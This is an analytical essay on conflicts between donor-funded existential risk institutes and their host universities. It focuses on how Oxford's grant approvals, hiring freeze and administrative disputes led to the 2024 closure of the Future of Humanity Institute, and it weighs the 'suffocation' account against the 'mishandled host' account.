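# Conflicts between donor-funded existential risk institutes and their host universities

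## How a donor-funded institute works inside a university

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects, especially how humanity might end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and private money paid for most of its work. In 2018 its largest funder, the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), awarded it £13.3 million. In his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's first researchers, calls the donation behind this grant the largest at the time in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. The institute left a large part of the grant unspent. Sandberg writes that the Faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024.

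In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and attributes it to "the university" rather than to the Faculty. He adds that negotiation occasionally eased it. Oxford has said little, and it answered Ough's detailed questions with the general statement it had issued on the closure.

FHI could not employ anyone itself, even with millions of pounds available, because the University legally held the money and employed the staff. Several people within the University had to agree before that money could be used to pay staff.

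### Why donors and universities made the arrangement

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI are the usual candidates. In 2005 it was hard to get academic funding for this subject. Sandberg observes that academic funders prefer topics with prestige, a track record and a clear home discipline, and FHI could offer none of these. Its first money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. By Ough's account, this was the largest donation the University had received until then. A small part of it paid for FHI's first three years.

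Much of the later money for existential risk research came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It first focused on poverty in the developing world. Many of its members came to believe that protecting the long-run future mattered more, which led them to existential risk. Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, was a senior researcher at FHI.

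An independent think tank would have had fewer rules, but a university could offer a donor its reputation. Bostrom wrote a poem in 2018 in which Oxford's gowns shield the institute's odder ideas from ridicule, and Ough found that staff were reluctant to leave the University even when relations were bad, because they valued the association. FHI could also fund doctoral students already at Oxford, and it drew them from law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. Oxford can sponsor work visas for researchers from abroad, and it is already a charity, so a donor doesn't need to set one up. FHI was also close to scholars in other fields, and for years it shared offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, another Oxford institute.

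Oxford needs outside money, which its *Donations and research funding* describes as necessary to the University's mission. FHI also brought public attention through staff who spoke to the British parliament and the United Nations, and it started a line of research that Oxford did not otherwise have. The closure statement acknowledged FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field".

### Oxford's layers

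The University of Oxford is a single civil corporation, which Parliament incorporated in 1571. Its charity trustees are the members of Council, its executive body, according to the University's *University as charity*. Council leaves day-to-day decisions on finance and planning to the four academic divisions below it, according to the University's *Governance and finance*. One of these, the Humanities Division, contains nine faculties, including Philosophy. Faculty boards report to the board of their division. FHI was at the lowest level of this structure, as a group within the Faculty of Philosophy.

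Oxford's colleges are outside the University's administrative hierarchy. The University of Oxford's *Organisational structure* describes them as legally independent institutions, each with its own statutes, endowment and governing body, and the University's financial regulations do not bind them. Most college fellows also hold University posts, so colleges and University departments are in constant contact. But when FHI held a workshop at St Hilda's College in 2007, the college did not gain any say over FHI's budget.

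Sandberg describes the Oxford Martin School, which grew out of James Martin's gift, as an interdisciplinary structure that crossed the boundaries between faculties and colleges. The School gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and supported its policy work abroad. Yet FHI kept its account within the Faculty, and members of the Faculty sat on its appointment panels. The School arguably had more interest in FHI's success than any other part of Oxford, but the Faculty had to administer it.

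The University of Oxford has legal personality, which means it can own property, employ people and sign contracts in its own name. A research group inside one of its faculties does not, because the University is a single corporation and has rules on who may sign for it. Under its financial regulations, *Council Regulations 1 of 2010* (2010), the Vice-Chancellor and the Registrar may sign any contract. The Executive Director of Research Services, the central office for research funding, may sign research contracts. The head of a department or other unit may sign only contracts that are part of the unit's ordinary business and involve funds under that person's delegated control. The regulations' definition of a contract includes memoranda of understanding and letters of intent, so an institute director who wanted to agree even a loose plan of cooperation with a company would need someone with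 authority to sign it.

A faculty is part of the University and acts under powers the University has delegated to it, so the difference between Sandberg and Ough over who imposed the freeze is smaller than it looks. Neither account establishes which officer took the decision or under which rule.

### The path of a grant

Suppose a foundation wants to pay for five researchers at an institute like FHI for four years. Oxford's financial regulations, as amended to August 2023, show most of the route the money would have taken during FHI's last years. The university's recruitment guidance is more recent, and its details may have been different in 2020.

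The University of Oxford first has to classify the funding it receives. Its *Donations* distinguishes gifts from grants and contracts. A donor may not keep any control, explicit or implicit, over a gift once the University has accepted it. A grant pays for specific research under constraints that the sponsor sets, and a contract obliges the University to deliver a defined result. Gifts pass through the University's fundraising office and its Gift Registry, while Research Services negotiates grants and research contracts.

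If the foundation prefers a grant, the institute needs someone with authority in the department to approve the application and its budget in an online costing system. The University of Oxford's *Arranging delegations of authority* explains that this approval covers any deficit, meaning the gap between what the funder will pay and the full cost of the work, including overheads. The application goes out through Research Services only after this approval, so the department can stop it before the funder sees it.

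The University must then decide whether to accept the money. Oxford reviews every gift or research award of £20,000 or more, and smaller gifts from the same donor once they add up to that sum. If the responsible Pro-Vice-Chancellor, a senior officer of the University, judges that the money may breach its guidelines, the case must go to the Committee to Review Donations and Research Funding. Christ Church adopted these guidelines in 2020, and its *Ethical Gift Giving Policy* sets them out. They require the University to refuse the proceeds of crime and to consider whether the funding might limit academic freedom, create conflicts of interest or tie Oxford to someone who has attracted serious adverse publicity. The Faculty has no formal part in this decision, which central officers and their committee make. If they approve the funding, Research Services agrees the terms and an authorised officer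 signs. Oxford will reconsider money it has already accepted if damaging facts emerge that it could not reasonably have known.

The money then enters a University bank account as the University's income. The department cannot spend a gift with a restricted purpose until it has sent the central finance office written confirmation of that purpose and finance staff have set up a code or project for the money. Sandberg describes a small grant that took 308 emails to reach FHI's account within the Faculty after both the funder and the University had approved it. A head of department can commit spending of up to £100,000, a divisional board up to £1 million, and the University's planning and resource committee up to £5 million. Larger sums need Council's approval.

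So far the institute has funds but no researchers. Each of the five posts needs a business case and authorisation from the department, the division or both, depending on local practice. The University of Oxford's *Planning a recruitment* also requires the department, before it advertises a post, to confirm that funding will last for the whole proposed contract and to have the post graded, which fixes its place on the pay scale. Refusal or delay at this point leaves the grant unspent.

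The University-wide recruitment freeze that Oxford introduced on 21 April 2020, early in the pandemic, does not account for the freeze that FHI describes, which barred it from hiring researchers with Open Philanthropy's money. The University of Oxford's *Recruitment freeze and Redeployment Protocol* was aimed at posts that the University itself paid for. It exempted research posts in all but the most senior grades if external grants covered them entirely, and left decisions about those posts to departments. A summary table in the same document lists even externally funded administrative posts as going to the division and a central panel, so the general freeze might have slowed FHI's hiring of operations staff.

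Once a post is approved, a selection panel interviews the candidates. Its members must be Oxford staff, with an outside expert where appropriate, and it can only recommend a candidate to the head of department. Sandberg was interviewed in the Faculty's Ryle Room, where, according to Ough, he explained some neuroscience to the Faculty staff assessing him.

The last step is the employment contract, which a department may issue only with written authorisation from the University's personnel office. A contract for someone on outside money may not normally outlast that money, so most researchers on grants have fixed-term contracts, which end on a set date unless the department renews them. Under the University of Oxford's *Managing and ending fixed-term contracts*, departments should consider the alternatives to expiry at least four months before the end date. Sandberg says that FHI offered extensions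 to perhaps 30% of the people it hired, and that short contracts were the only practical way to part with those who did not fit. But these contracts also left FHI exposed, because a department can empty an institute by letting its contracts expire.

When the University accepts a grant, it does not promise that a department will approve the posts the grant is meant to pay for. Different people make the two decisions, on different grounds and sometimes years apart. This is how FHI could have plenty of money and still be unable to hire, though it doesn't explain why anyone would want to stop it from hiring.

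### Three kinds of control

An institute can be independent in one respect and tightly constrained in another, so "independence", the term often used to describe disputes between institutes and universities, is too vague to be much use.

Bostrom and his colleagues largely decided what FHI studied and published, although funders had a good deal of influence over this in the early years. Sandberg recalls work on less relevant subjects to pay the bills, and between 2013 and 2016 the reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for a collaboration on risk in the insurance business. In its *Donor Charter* (2024), which dates from a few months after FHI closed, the University of Oxford promises to refuse any gift with a condition that would compromise freedom of inquiry.

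Control over appointments and money is the power to approve posts, choose people, renew contracts and accept or spend funds. Almost every step in the path of a grant involves this power, which the department, the division and the central offices share. Donors have little of it once they have given, though they can still withhold the next gift. Under the same charter, Oxford keeps the right to nominate candidates and run the search even for an academic post that a donor has paid for, and a donor's expressed wishes create no legal obligation.

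Control over daily administration covers purchases, travel, email and premises, and how quickly each is handled. For example, a buyer must obtain two written quotes for a purchase of between £2,500 and £25,000 from a supplier not on the University's preferred list. Ough reports that FHI's staff were reproved for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI's staff and the University's administrators dealt with each other over such rules from week to week, though no single rule decides what an institute becomes.

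In practice, a university's control over hiring can also limit what an institute studies. Sandberg writes that some of FHI's early research hires had to produce work that outside faculty members on the appointment panels could follow, and that senior hires whose home discipline lay in another faculty were nearly impossible to arrange. The Faculty's say in whom FHI could hire was enough to narrow the range of questions it could take up, even without instructions on what to study.

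## What happened to the Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2024

### A three-year project

FHI began in 2005 as one of the institutes of the James Martin 21st Century School, since renamed the Oxford Martin School, with three years of funding from James Martin's gift. It is less clear how Bostrom got the money. According to Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), Bostrom heard from a fellow philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that Martin planned to fund research on the future, and then made his case to the University's development office. Former staff also describe a dinner where Oxford seated Bostrom next to Martin. Bostrom can no longer say when each dinner took place, and Martin died in 2013.

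The ethics of human enhancement took up much of FHI's first few years, and existential risk was not yet its main subject. *The Philosophy of the Future* (2005), a Leiter Reports blog post from the institute's first months, quotes FHI's plan to ask "which parts of the transhuman vision are worth achieving". Transhumanists hope to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans well beyond their present limits. The European Union paid for FHI's first major project, which studied the ethics of enhancement from 2006 to 2008. FHI also researched catastrophes during this period. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and FHI held a conference on the subject. AI became central after 2009, when Bostrom started a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. He published the result in 2014 as *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller.

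Bostrom had only three salaried researchers in the early years, yet by Sandberg's count FHI produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007.

Sandberg attributes 60% of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 to the Martin School, 20% to the reinsurer Amlin and 20% to private donors. The sums he gives roughly match these shares. The School provided an initial £1.3 million, then £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014 for a programme on future technology. Amlin paid £0.9 million, and a small number of individuals gave £760,000. The total was about £4.2 million, or less than £400,000 a year.

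FHI must have had other income. Sandberg's three categories don't cover the European Union's project or the $1.8 million that FHI researchers received in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, though he mentions both elsewhere in his history. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), which sets out the case for a grant, puts FHI's income and spending at about £1 million a year and describes most of its funding as academic grants. FHI's funders then included the European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust. FHI's own 60/20/20 split probably leaves out competitive research grants.

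The Oxford Martin School funded FHI until 2015, according to the school's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). After that, FHI relied mainly on funders outside Oxford.

### Open Philanthropy and the growth to 40 staff

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £1,620,452 to FHI for general support. FHI planned to add £1 million of it to its unrestricted reserves, which stood at about £327,000, and to spend the rest on junior staff. Larger reserves would let it offer someone a job before knowing whether a grant application had succeeded, or keep a researcher on between grants. Open Philanthropy also recorded its concern that FHI's junior researchers worked without much supervision. It thought Bostrom accounted for a substantial fraction of the most important work, so additional money might bring diminishing returns.

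Open Philanthropy offered far more in 2018 anyway. The £13.3 million usually cited for that award was a maximum. The Oxford Martin School announced a donation of "up to" that amount, with £6 million committed at the start and further funds set aside for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy's entry for the award, *Future of Humanity Institute*, gives a maximum of £13,428,434 over three years. When the amount was last updated, in January 2021, Open Philanthropy had committed $12,250,810, worth between £9 million and £10 million at the exchange rates of those years. The remainder depended on successful hiring.

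Spread evenly over three years, the full award came to more than £4 million a year, at least four times what FHI had been spending in 2017. The largest parts were for a training programme led by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, for biosecurity researchers and for FHI's Governance of AI Program, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI. The award would also fully fund up to eight graduate students. FHI could spend most of this money only by recruiting quickly, and every post had to go through the University's approval process.

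Sandberg blames the unspent part of the grant first on the Faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring and then on its hiring freezes. He doesn't say how much was left. The funder had made some of the award conditional on hiring, so part of the "unspent" money may never have reached Oxford. In that case, the freezes would have cut FHI's income as well as its staff.

The 2018 award was the largest of the eight grants to FHI that Open Philanthropy lists, which total about $20.4 million. The others include $1,586,224 for Cotton-Barratt's Research Scholars Programme and $939,263 for new doctoral positions.

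By Sandberg's estimate, FHI grew to a peak of around 40 staff in the years just before the pandemic, plus interns, summer fellows and academic visitors. He describes standing-room-only meetings and desks wherever they would fit. The Governance of AI Program, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe set up in 2017, eventually became the institute's largest team. The Research Scholars Programme began in 2018 and gave promising young researchers two years at the institute.

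### When the freeze began

One staff member told Ough that in 2019 FHI's staff listed threats to the institute in a shared document, and that many named some version of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when, as he saw it, new rules and procedures were accumulating. Both men spoke with hindsight, after the closure, but if their memories are right, relations were already bad before the pandemic.

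The accounts of the freeze give three slightly different dates. The Future of Humanity Institute gave the first in a statement on its website when it closed. Sandberg's history uses almost the same wording, so the two are not independent sources. Ough, who interviewed former staff, gives the second. The third comes from a former employee who posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as jtm and stressed that they had never known much beyond what they learned from conversations with other researchers and a few University emails.

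| Source | Start of the freeze | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2020 | Fundraising and hiring |
| Ough | Late 2020 | Hiring of staff and research scholars, and fundraising |
| jtm | Early 2021 | Hiring |

These dates are easy to reconcile. According to jtm, the Research Scholars Programme tried to recruit a new group in January 2021 but could not. If the order came in the last months of 2020, a junior researcher might well have noticed it only when the recruitment failed. The same employee believed that their job offer had come in late 2020, although they did not start until October 2021, so FHI may have been able to honour offers it had already made. Late 2020 is the best estimate. The order itself, or minutes of the meeting that approved it, would settle the date.

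Ough does not say on what terms negotiation sometimes eased the freeze, or how many people FHI hired in these intervals.

It is also unclear how strictly the freeze applied to fundraising. During the freeze, in April 2021 by jtm's account, Open Philanthropy recommended another $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's programmes for early-career researchers, to be paid through the University. Either the freeze allowed exceptions, or the funder recommended a grant that FHI was not free to use. When jtm later wrote about the grant, the Research Scholars Programme had still taken on no new scholars.

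### Was it only the pandemic?

Another participant in the forum discussion, whom jtm quoted and answered, argued that FHI was simply caught up in Oxford's general recruitment freeze of April 2020. This person wrote that the whole University had paused hiring when Covid hit, and that such freezes are normal when money is tight.

Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reported at the time that the general freeze did not apply to research posts fully funded by external grants. Another Oxford department, the Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences, told applicants for such posts in *Recruitment Process during COVID-19* (2020) that some of its recruitment was going ahead. The BBC's *Coronavirus* reported that the Vice-Chancellor, Louise Richardson, introduced the general measures for an initial 12 months. FHI's freeze also started about six months later than these measures, and it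 was still holding the institute back in 2022.

The exemption may not have covered FHI automatically. It was for posts funded by external grants, and Oxford had called the 2018 award a donation, which was subject to different rules. FHI might therefore have needed special permission to hire even under the general rules, at least for a time.

But the same problem should have affected the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which studies how to do the most good with limited resources. GPI was also in the Faculty of Philosophy, used the same offices as FHI and had some of the same funders. According to jtm, GPI went on recruiting long after FHI had stopped. The other participant objected that GPI bypassed the department with help from an outside body, the Forethought Foundation. As far as jtm knew, though, GPI itself had hired most or all of its staff as University employees.

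This comparison is the best evidence that the freeze was specific to FHI, since neither the pandemic nor the Faculty's general rules prevented another donor-funded institute from hiring. It does not explain why the Faculty treated FHI differently. In a resignation letter of August 2021 that jtm cites, a senior colleague blamed FHI's inability to hire or raise funds on an "unreasonably bad relationship with the faculty."

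jtm also said that the Faculty formally reviewed FHI in early 2022, but that they never heard the outcome. The other participant suggested that the review was probably routine and covered every department. jtm replied that conversations among staff and an email from the Faculty, which they still had, gave them the impression that it concerned FHI alone. The email makes it fairly credible that a review took place, but the review's terms of reference and findings would be far more useful. They might show whether the Faculty had set FHI conditions for lifting the freeze, and whether FHI had met them.

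### A shrinking institute

In 2021 FHI left Littlegate House, its cramped offices in the centre of Oxford, for Trajan House on the edge of the city, which it shared with GPI, the Centre for Effective Altruism and several like-minded nonprofits. Open Philanthropy, FHI's main funder, had recommended two grants totalling $776,271, to the University and to the Centre for Effective Altruism, to support the office. According to Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation*, it recommended another £1.5 million for the shared premises in December 2022, two years into the freeze, so the donors evidently still expected FHI to need an office.

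The Governance of AI Program left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent organisation, and Cotton-Barratt resigned that August with a letter criticising Bostrom's management. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations roles, left in June 2022. Ough reports that FHI's headcount had by then fallen to its level when Singh arrived in 2017. To replace her, the Faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

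FHI could lose this many people without the Faculty dismissing anyone. Research scholars came for two years, so once the programme could not recruit in January 2021, its last scholars were bound to leave by about the end of 2022. FHI could not re-advertise vacated posts, so each departure was permanent, and the institute became less attractive to the remaining staff as it shrank.

Sandberg blames the freeze for the loss of FHI's lead researchers and most of its junior ones. jtm's account is more mixed. They went part-time after a few months because another organisation had a more cohesive strategy and more concrete projects. They later resigned altogether, citing a lack of management, support and strategy at FHI, and said that by the end they no longer wanted to be associated with it. When asked, jtm said that people had often left because they found better alternatives. The freeze explains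 why FHI could not replace those who left, but some of them would probably have gone anyway.

Staff also tried to work around the restrictions. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to argue to the Vice-Chancellor for greater autonomy, and former staff told Ough that Oxford reacted badly. Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 for FHI's administrative and operational costs and routed it through a charity outside the University, Effective Ventures Foundation UK. Senior staff looked for another home for the institute, inside or outside Oxford, but did not find one.

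Two events then weakened FHI's position further. In late 2022 the cryptocurrency business of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major backer of effective altruism, collapsed amid fraud. In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, with an apology, and Oxford suspended him while it investigated. He returned to his duties that August. During the suspension he was not allowed to contact his colleagues. FHI's staff wanted to know what would become of the institute, but Ough was told that the University refused to discuss it with them, saying it was a matter for the director.

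### The closure

In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff, according to the closure statement and Sandberg. Oxford did not mention this decision in its statements to the press. The decision would have ended FHI gradually as contracts ran out, and Bostrom seems to have expected this. He told Ough he had imagined that the Faculty would "let us bleed out".

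Instead, the University set an end date. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had been at FHI since 2019, was at his desk in Trajan House in March 2024 when a University IT worker told him that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. Hammond said he was not even surprised to hear it that way. Oxford's research archive received Sandberg's final history of the institute on 12 April, four days before FHI closed on 16 April 2024. University staff then barred the building's other occupants from using the empty room.

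Oxford gave the press two short statements. A spokesperson told the student paper Cherwell (*Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*) that the University had taken "the difficult decision" to close FHI, and thanked the research team for an important contribution to the study of humanity's future. The statement to the Oxford Times came closer to giving a reason: "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research." The spokesperson described this as part of the University's governance and continued, "After such consideration, the decision was made to close the Future of Humanity Institute." The spokesperson added that researchers elsewhere in the University would probably continue work in the field.

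Oxford did not say which body had made the decision, what was wrong with the existing structure or what alternatives it had considered. It did not mention the freeze or the review, or explain why an institute with a willing donor could not hire. The remark about researchers elsewhere suggests that the University did not object to the subject itself. Otherwise, the statement is compatible with almost any account of the conflict, including those of FHI's critics and former staff.

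Bostrom told Ough that Oxford had given him a more specific reason, which was that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" (staff time and administrative capacity) to manage FHI. He says he also asked whether the 1996 email had played any part, and the University told him it had not. According to Ough, Oxford has neither confirmed nor contradicted his account.

A shortage of capacity would fit Sandberg's remark that the Faculty had struggled to process FHI's hiring even before the freeze. More money would not necessarily have fixed it. The $400,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for FHI's administration went to an outside charity and could not add staff to the Faculty's own office, which still had to handle FHI's posts and payments. But within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty, to think about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes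 that the University meant it to replace FHI. He offers no direct evidence, and a new lab might need much less administration than FHI did. Still, the announcement makes it hard to believe that the Faculty had no capacity at all for another institute concerned with the future of AI.

Ough's chapter, published in 2025, a year after the closure, contains no new statement from Oxford. Bostrom called the situation with the Faculty "intolerable", though he was gentle about the individuals who worked there, and said he had no wish to return to academic life. GPI, which had kept hiring while FHI could not, was still open when Ough wrote. It has since closed too, according to Effective Ventures Foundation UK's accounts for the year to June 2025 (EV UK, 2025).

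## The view that the Faculty's administration suffocated the institute

Sandberg writes that FHI suffered "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" in its last years. Bostrom holds much the same view, as does Carrick Flynn, a Yale-trained lawyer who worked in FHI's administration and wrote after the closure that Oxford had killed the institute over several years. All three were insiders, and Sandberg admits that his history is not unbiased. Sandberg, at least, did not start out hostile to Oxford, since he recalls in his 2024 blog post *Thoughts at the End of an Era* that he realised soon after moving there in 2006 that it was his kind of place.

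### Neglected questions and slow rules

FHI looked for important questions that few academics studied, did enough work to show that progress was possible, and left the subject to others once a field had formed. Such questions have no established method and often no obvious home department. Bostrom told Ough that he therefore wanted "brainpower especially", and people willing to work without a clear method. He wanted to hire them quickly, and to work with companies and hold conferences without negotiating each step with the University.

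In Bostrom's view, the Faculty hired someone to teach ancient philosophy and expected to replace them with another ancient philosopher 40 years later. This is a caricature, but a department that teaches the same courses for decades has less reason to hurry than an institute whose subject changes every few years. Cherwell reports that Bostrom also complained of a "pressure to conform".

FHI's staff also had a philosophical reason for a sense of urgency that the University did not share. In a paper on what he called astronomical waste, Bostrom argued that the future could contain so much happiness that any delay in reaching it is an enormous loss. Ough points out that for anyone who accepts this argument, inefficiency is a profound wrong.

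### Emails, appointments and a lost forecast

Flynn, the administrator, had to handle the 308 emails about a small, already approved grant. FHI's staff jokingly turned the number into a unit of work called "the Oxford". At five minutes each, the emails would have taken about 26 hours, or more than three working days. Much of this work would probably have been the same for a grant ten times as large, so such procedures are hardest on an institute that depends on many small grants.

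The number is striking, but nobody has published a similar count for another Oxford institute, so it can't show whether the Faculty treated FHI worse than anyone else.

Hiring was a more serious problem. FHI struggled to appoint senior people from other disciplines. Sandberg says that it also could not hire people without a conventional academic background, such as a postdoctoral post at an elite university, and that in practice this blocked some candidates from under-represented groups. A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that FHI once lost a new recruit because the Faculty was so slow.

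Even with these barriers, FHI employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers, according to Ough, and a political scientist, Allan Dafoe, set up its largest team. Hiring from other disciplines seems to have been hardest for senior posts. A shortage of senior researchers might help explain the thin supervision of junior staff that worried Open Philanthropy, though neither Sandberg nor the funder makes that connection.

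The most detailed case of lost work concerns COVID-19. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, started the Epidemic Forecasting project early in the pandemic, after trying for about two weeks to persuade better-placed people to do something similar. The project combined skilled forecasters' judgement with mathematical models, and its website showed how the epidemic might develop in most countries under no restrictions, a mild response or a strong one. Kulveit writes in *What we tried* that the team advised several state-level governments in Pakistan and joined a modelling group run by Africa's public health agency. The team turned down the health ministry of a country of more than 100 million people for lack of staff.

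By June 2020 the team wanted to forecast second waves about three months ahead. *How we failed* (Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech, 2022) estimates that this would have cost between $100,000 and $500,000. The team secured an offer from a large funder outside effective altruism, but Oxford could not accept the money in a way that let them contract forecasters in time. In Ough's slightly different account, the obstacle was the plan to hire outside software engineers. The team then tried to receive the grant through a charity, but the funder could pay only charities it had vetted, and its vetting would have been too slow and expensive for a donation of about $100,000. No effective altruist funder stepped in, and the expansion never happened.

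Kulveit and Leech published their account two years before FHI closed, so the closure can't have influenced it. But the account supports the suffocation view less than the short version of the story suggests. Kulveit and Leech blame both the University and the funder for inflexibility and do not mention the Faculty of Philosophy, and the episode took place some months before the freeze. The account is good evidence that Oxford's procedures were too slow for an emergency, but little evidence of how the Faculty treated FHI.

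Kulveit also mentions that a team at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government released a database of governments' pandemic measures at almost the same time as FHI released its own. The Blavatnik team had about 100 volunteers, and FHI dropped its database because it could not match them. Some people at Oxford could therefore move fast in 2020, although volunteers don't need the contracts that held up Kulveit's forecasters.

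### Testing the argument

Sandberg, Bostrom and Flynn do not set out their case as a formal argument, but it amounts to this:

1. FHI had the money to hire.
2. People outside Oxford valued its work.
3. The Faculty alone stopped it from hiring.
4. The Faculty therefore caused its decline.

The funder's records support the claim about money. Open Philanthropy had offered FHI far more than the institute managed to spend, and it kept recommending grants after the freeze began. But Ough notes that FHI had to fit new hires into Oxford's pay structure, and Bostrom complained that this left an administrator with a Yale law degree earning next to nothing.

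There is also good evidence that people outside Oxford valued the work, even during the freeze. In 2021 FHI co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, and a government minister mentioned it favourably in a speech. The prime minister quoted Toby Ord's book on existential risk at the United Nations that year. Kulveit's team published a study in *Science* on which pandemic restrictions worked. In its closing statement, FHI says that leading AI labs now pursue topics that researchers once struggled to pursue at the margins of one philosophy department.

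Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, told Ough that a good part of FHI's research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful to the understanding of global risk. The view that the Faculty suffocated FHI could still be true even if some of its work was poor, because there was enough outside demand to show that FHI wasn't shrinking for lack of interest.

The claim that the Faculty alone blocked hiring is much weaker. The evidence for it is that Flynn's 308 emails came after the University had approved the grant, and that GPI, in the same Faculty, went on hiring. But pay scales were a University matter, and Kulveit and Leech blame "Oxford" for the failed grant. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an early FHI administrator who later helped start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, says that the administrative load did not come only from the Faculty and that the breakdown in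 relations was not one-sided. He had left long before the freeze, so his account is more reliable on the early trouble than on the later stages.

The argument still supports the narrower conclusion that once FHI could not replace people on fixed-term contracts, it was bound to shrink, however much money it had and however good its work was. If the Faculty imposed the freeze, as FHI maintains, then the Faculty was the immediate cause of much of the decline after 2020. Whether it was also to blame depends on why it acted. The four steps above don't show whether the freeze was a response to serious problems at FHI or an attempt to get rid of a healthy institute.

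### Slow procedure or deliberate throttling

Most of the grievances that FHI's staff describe could have arisen without any ill will, because an office with too few staff and too many forms will hold up everyone who depends on it. This could explain the 308 emails, the lost recruit and the forecasting grant. It could also explain the dispute over the nap room in Trajan House, since the regulations that barred University employees from using it were probably not written to harm the institute.

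The freeze was different because someone had to decide on it. Every former FHI employee Ough interviewed believed it was one of several measures designed to throttle the institute's work. Bostrom told him that the new rules of 2019 and 2020 were all "instituted to throw sand into the gears". Several staff members said relations worsened after the Faculty gained a new chair in 2018.

The interviewees' unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had worked together, discussed these events with one another and lost the same institute. Ough does not say how many of them he asked, or that any of them had seen a document or heard a remark that revealed the Faculty's purpose. They could see what the Faculty did, but they largely had to infer its motives. One former employee wondered whether other academics were jealous of FHI, and a former employee of the Centre for Effective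 Altruism suspected personal grudges, but both offered only impressions.

GPI's continued hiring is better evidence that the Faculty singled FHI out. But the Faculty may have done so because it found FHI unusually hard to manage, without wanting the institute to fail.

The allegation that would matter most if true is that the Faculty of Philosophy sabotaged a plan to move FHI to the Faculty of Physics. FHI's senior staff discussed the move, and FHI staff suspected the sabotage. Bostrom says Oxford told him that the Faculty of Philosophy lacked the capacity to manage FHI. If that were the only problem, the Faculty should have been glad to hand the institute to another department, so an attempt to stop the transfer would count heavily against that explanation. But Ough reports only a suspicion, and the talks could have failed for other reasons. Physics may have decided that it did not want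 the work either.

Some facts fit poorly with a determined effort to destroy FHI. The freeze eased at times, and the Faculty lent FHI an administrator. The University and the Faculty had an obvious opportunity to remove Bostrom when they investigated him over his 1996 email, but in August 2023 a University representative told him that they did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. None of this rules out hostility, since the administrator was only part-time and the Faculty let the remaining contracts lapse soon after Bostrom's return.

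On the evidence so far, the Faculty or the University deliberately restricted FHI, but former staff have not shown that the purpose was to shrink it. Records of how long the Faculty took to approve posts at FHI and GPI before 2020 would help. If the Faculty approved GPI's requests much faster, slow procedure alone could not explain FHI's difficulties.

### The cost of heroic administration

Much of the extra work fell on FHI's operations staff, who ran its finances, hiring and offices. In a tribute printed in Sandberg's history, Bostrom describes their "heroic efforts" to keep the institute going. One administrator worked through his inbox over weekends. Tanya Singh worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks. Bostrom adds that even FHI's researchers probably didn't fully appreciate what was happening behind the scenes.

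Flynn, who was there, insists that the figures are not exaggerated. He is grateful to the people who worked these hours and believes they kept FHI alive long enough for its ideas to spread. But he has mixed feelings about celebrating them. He says that the work later had terrible consequences for their health, family lives and sometimes careers, and that no one should work so hard.

Ó hÉigeartaigh objects that FHI praised people for working "stupidly hard/long" when it should have invested in fixing "a clearly dysfunctional situation". This culture bothered him at the time and contributed to his decision to leave.

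Even allowing for his objection, the long hours are evidence that running FHI inside Oxford took a great deal of work, as Sandberg and Bostrom say. But they also kept the institute functioning, so its leaders could put off fixing the arrangement. FHI's researchers, shielded from the paperwork, would have had little idea how close the arrangement was to breaking down. Before the freeze, FHI could have tried to hire more administrators, although Oxford's pay scales limited what it could offer them and the Faculty would have had to process the posts.

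Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that by the time of the freeze there may have been too much animosity on both sides to fix the problem, but he says it could certainly have been fixed in FHI's early years.

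## The view that the institute mishandled its host

Ó hÉigeartaigh managed FHI's relations with Oxford for four years from 2011. Four days after FHI closed, he wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that Bostrom's handling of the Faculty was probably the biggest single cause of the closure. He called it "garden variety incompetence", a phrase he copied from the person he was answering. He later said he would have worded it differently in another context, but stood by the claim.

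Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Oxford's administration was poor and at times behaved very badly, but was not much worse than anyone should expect of a very old institution with more than 10,000 employees. Bostrom knew what Oxford was like, chose to be there and benefited from its reputation, so Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks he should have learned to work within its constraints or moved the institute elsewhere.

### The administrator who became an ally

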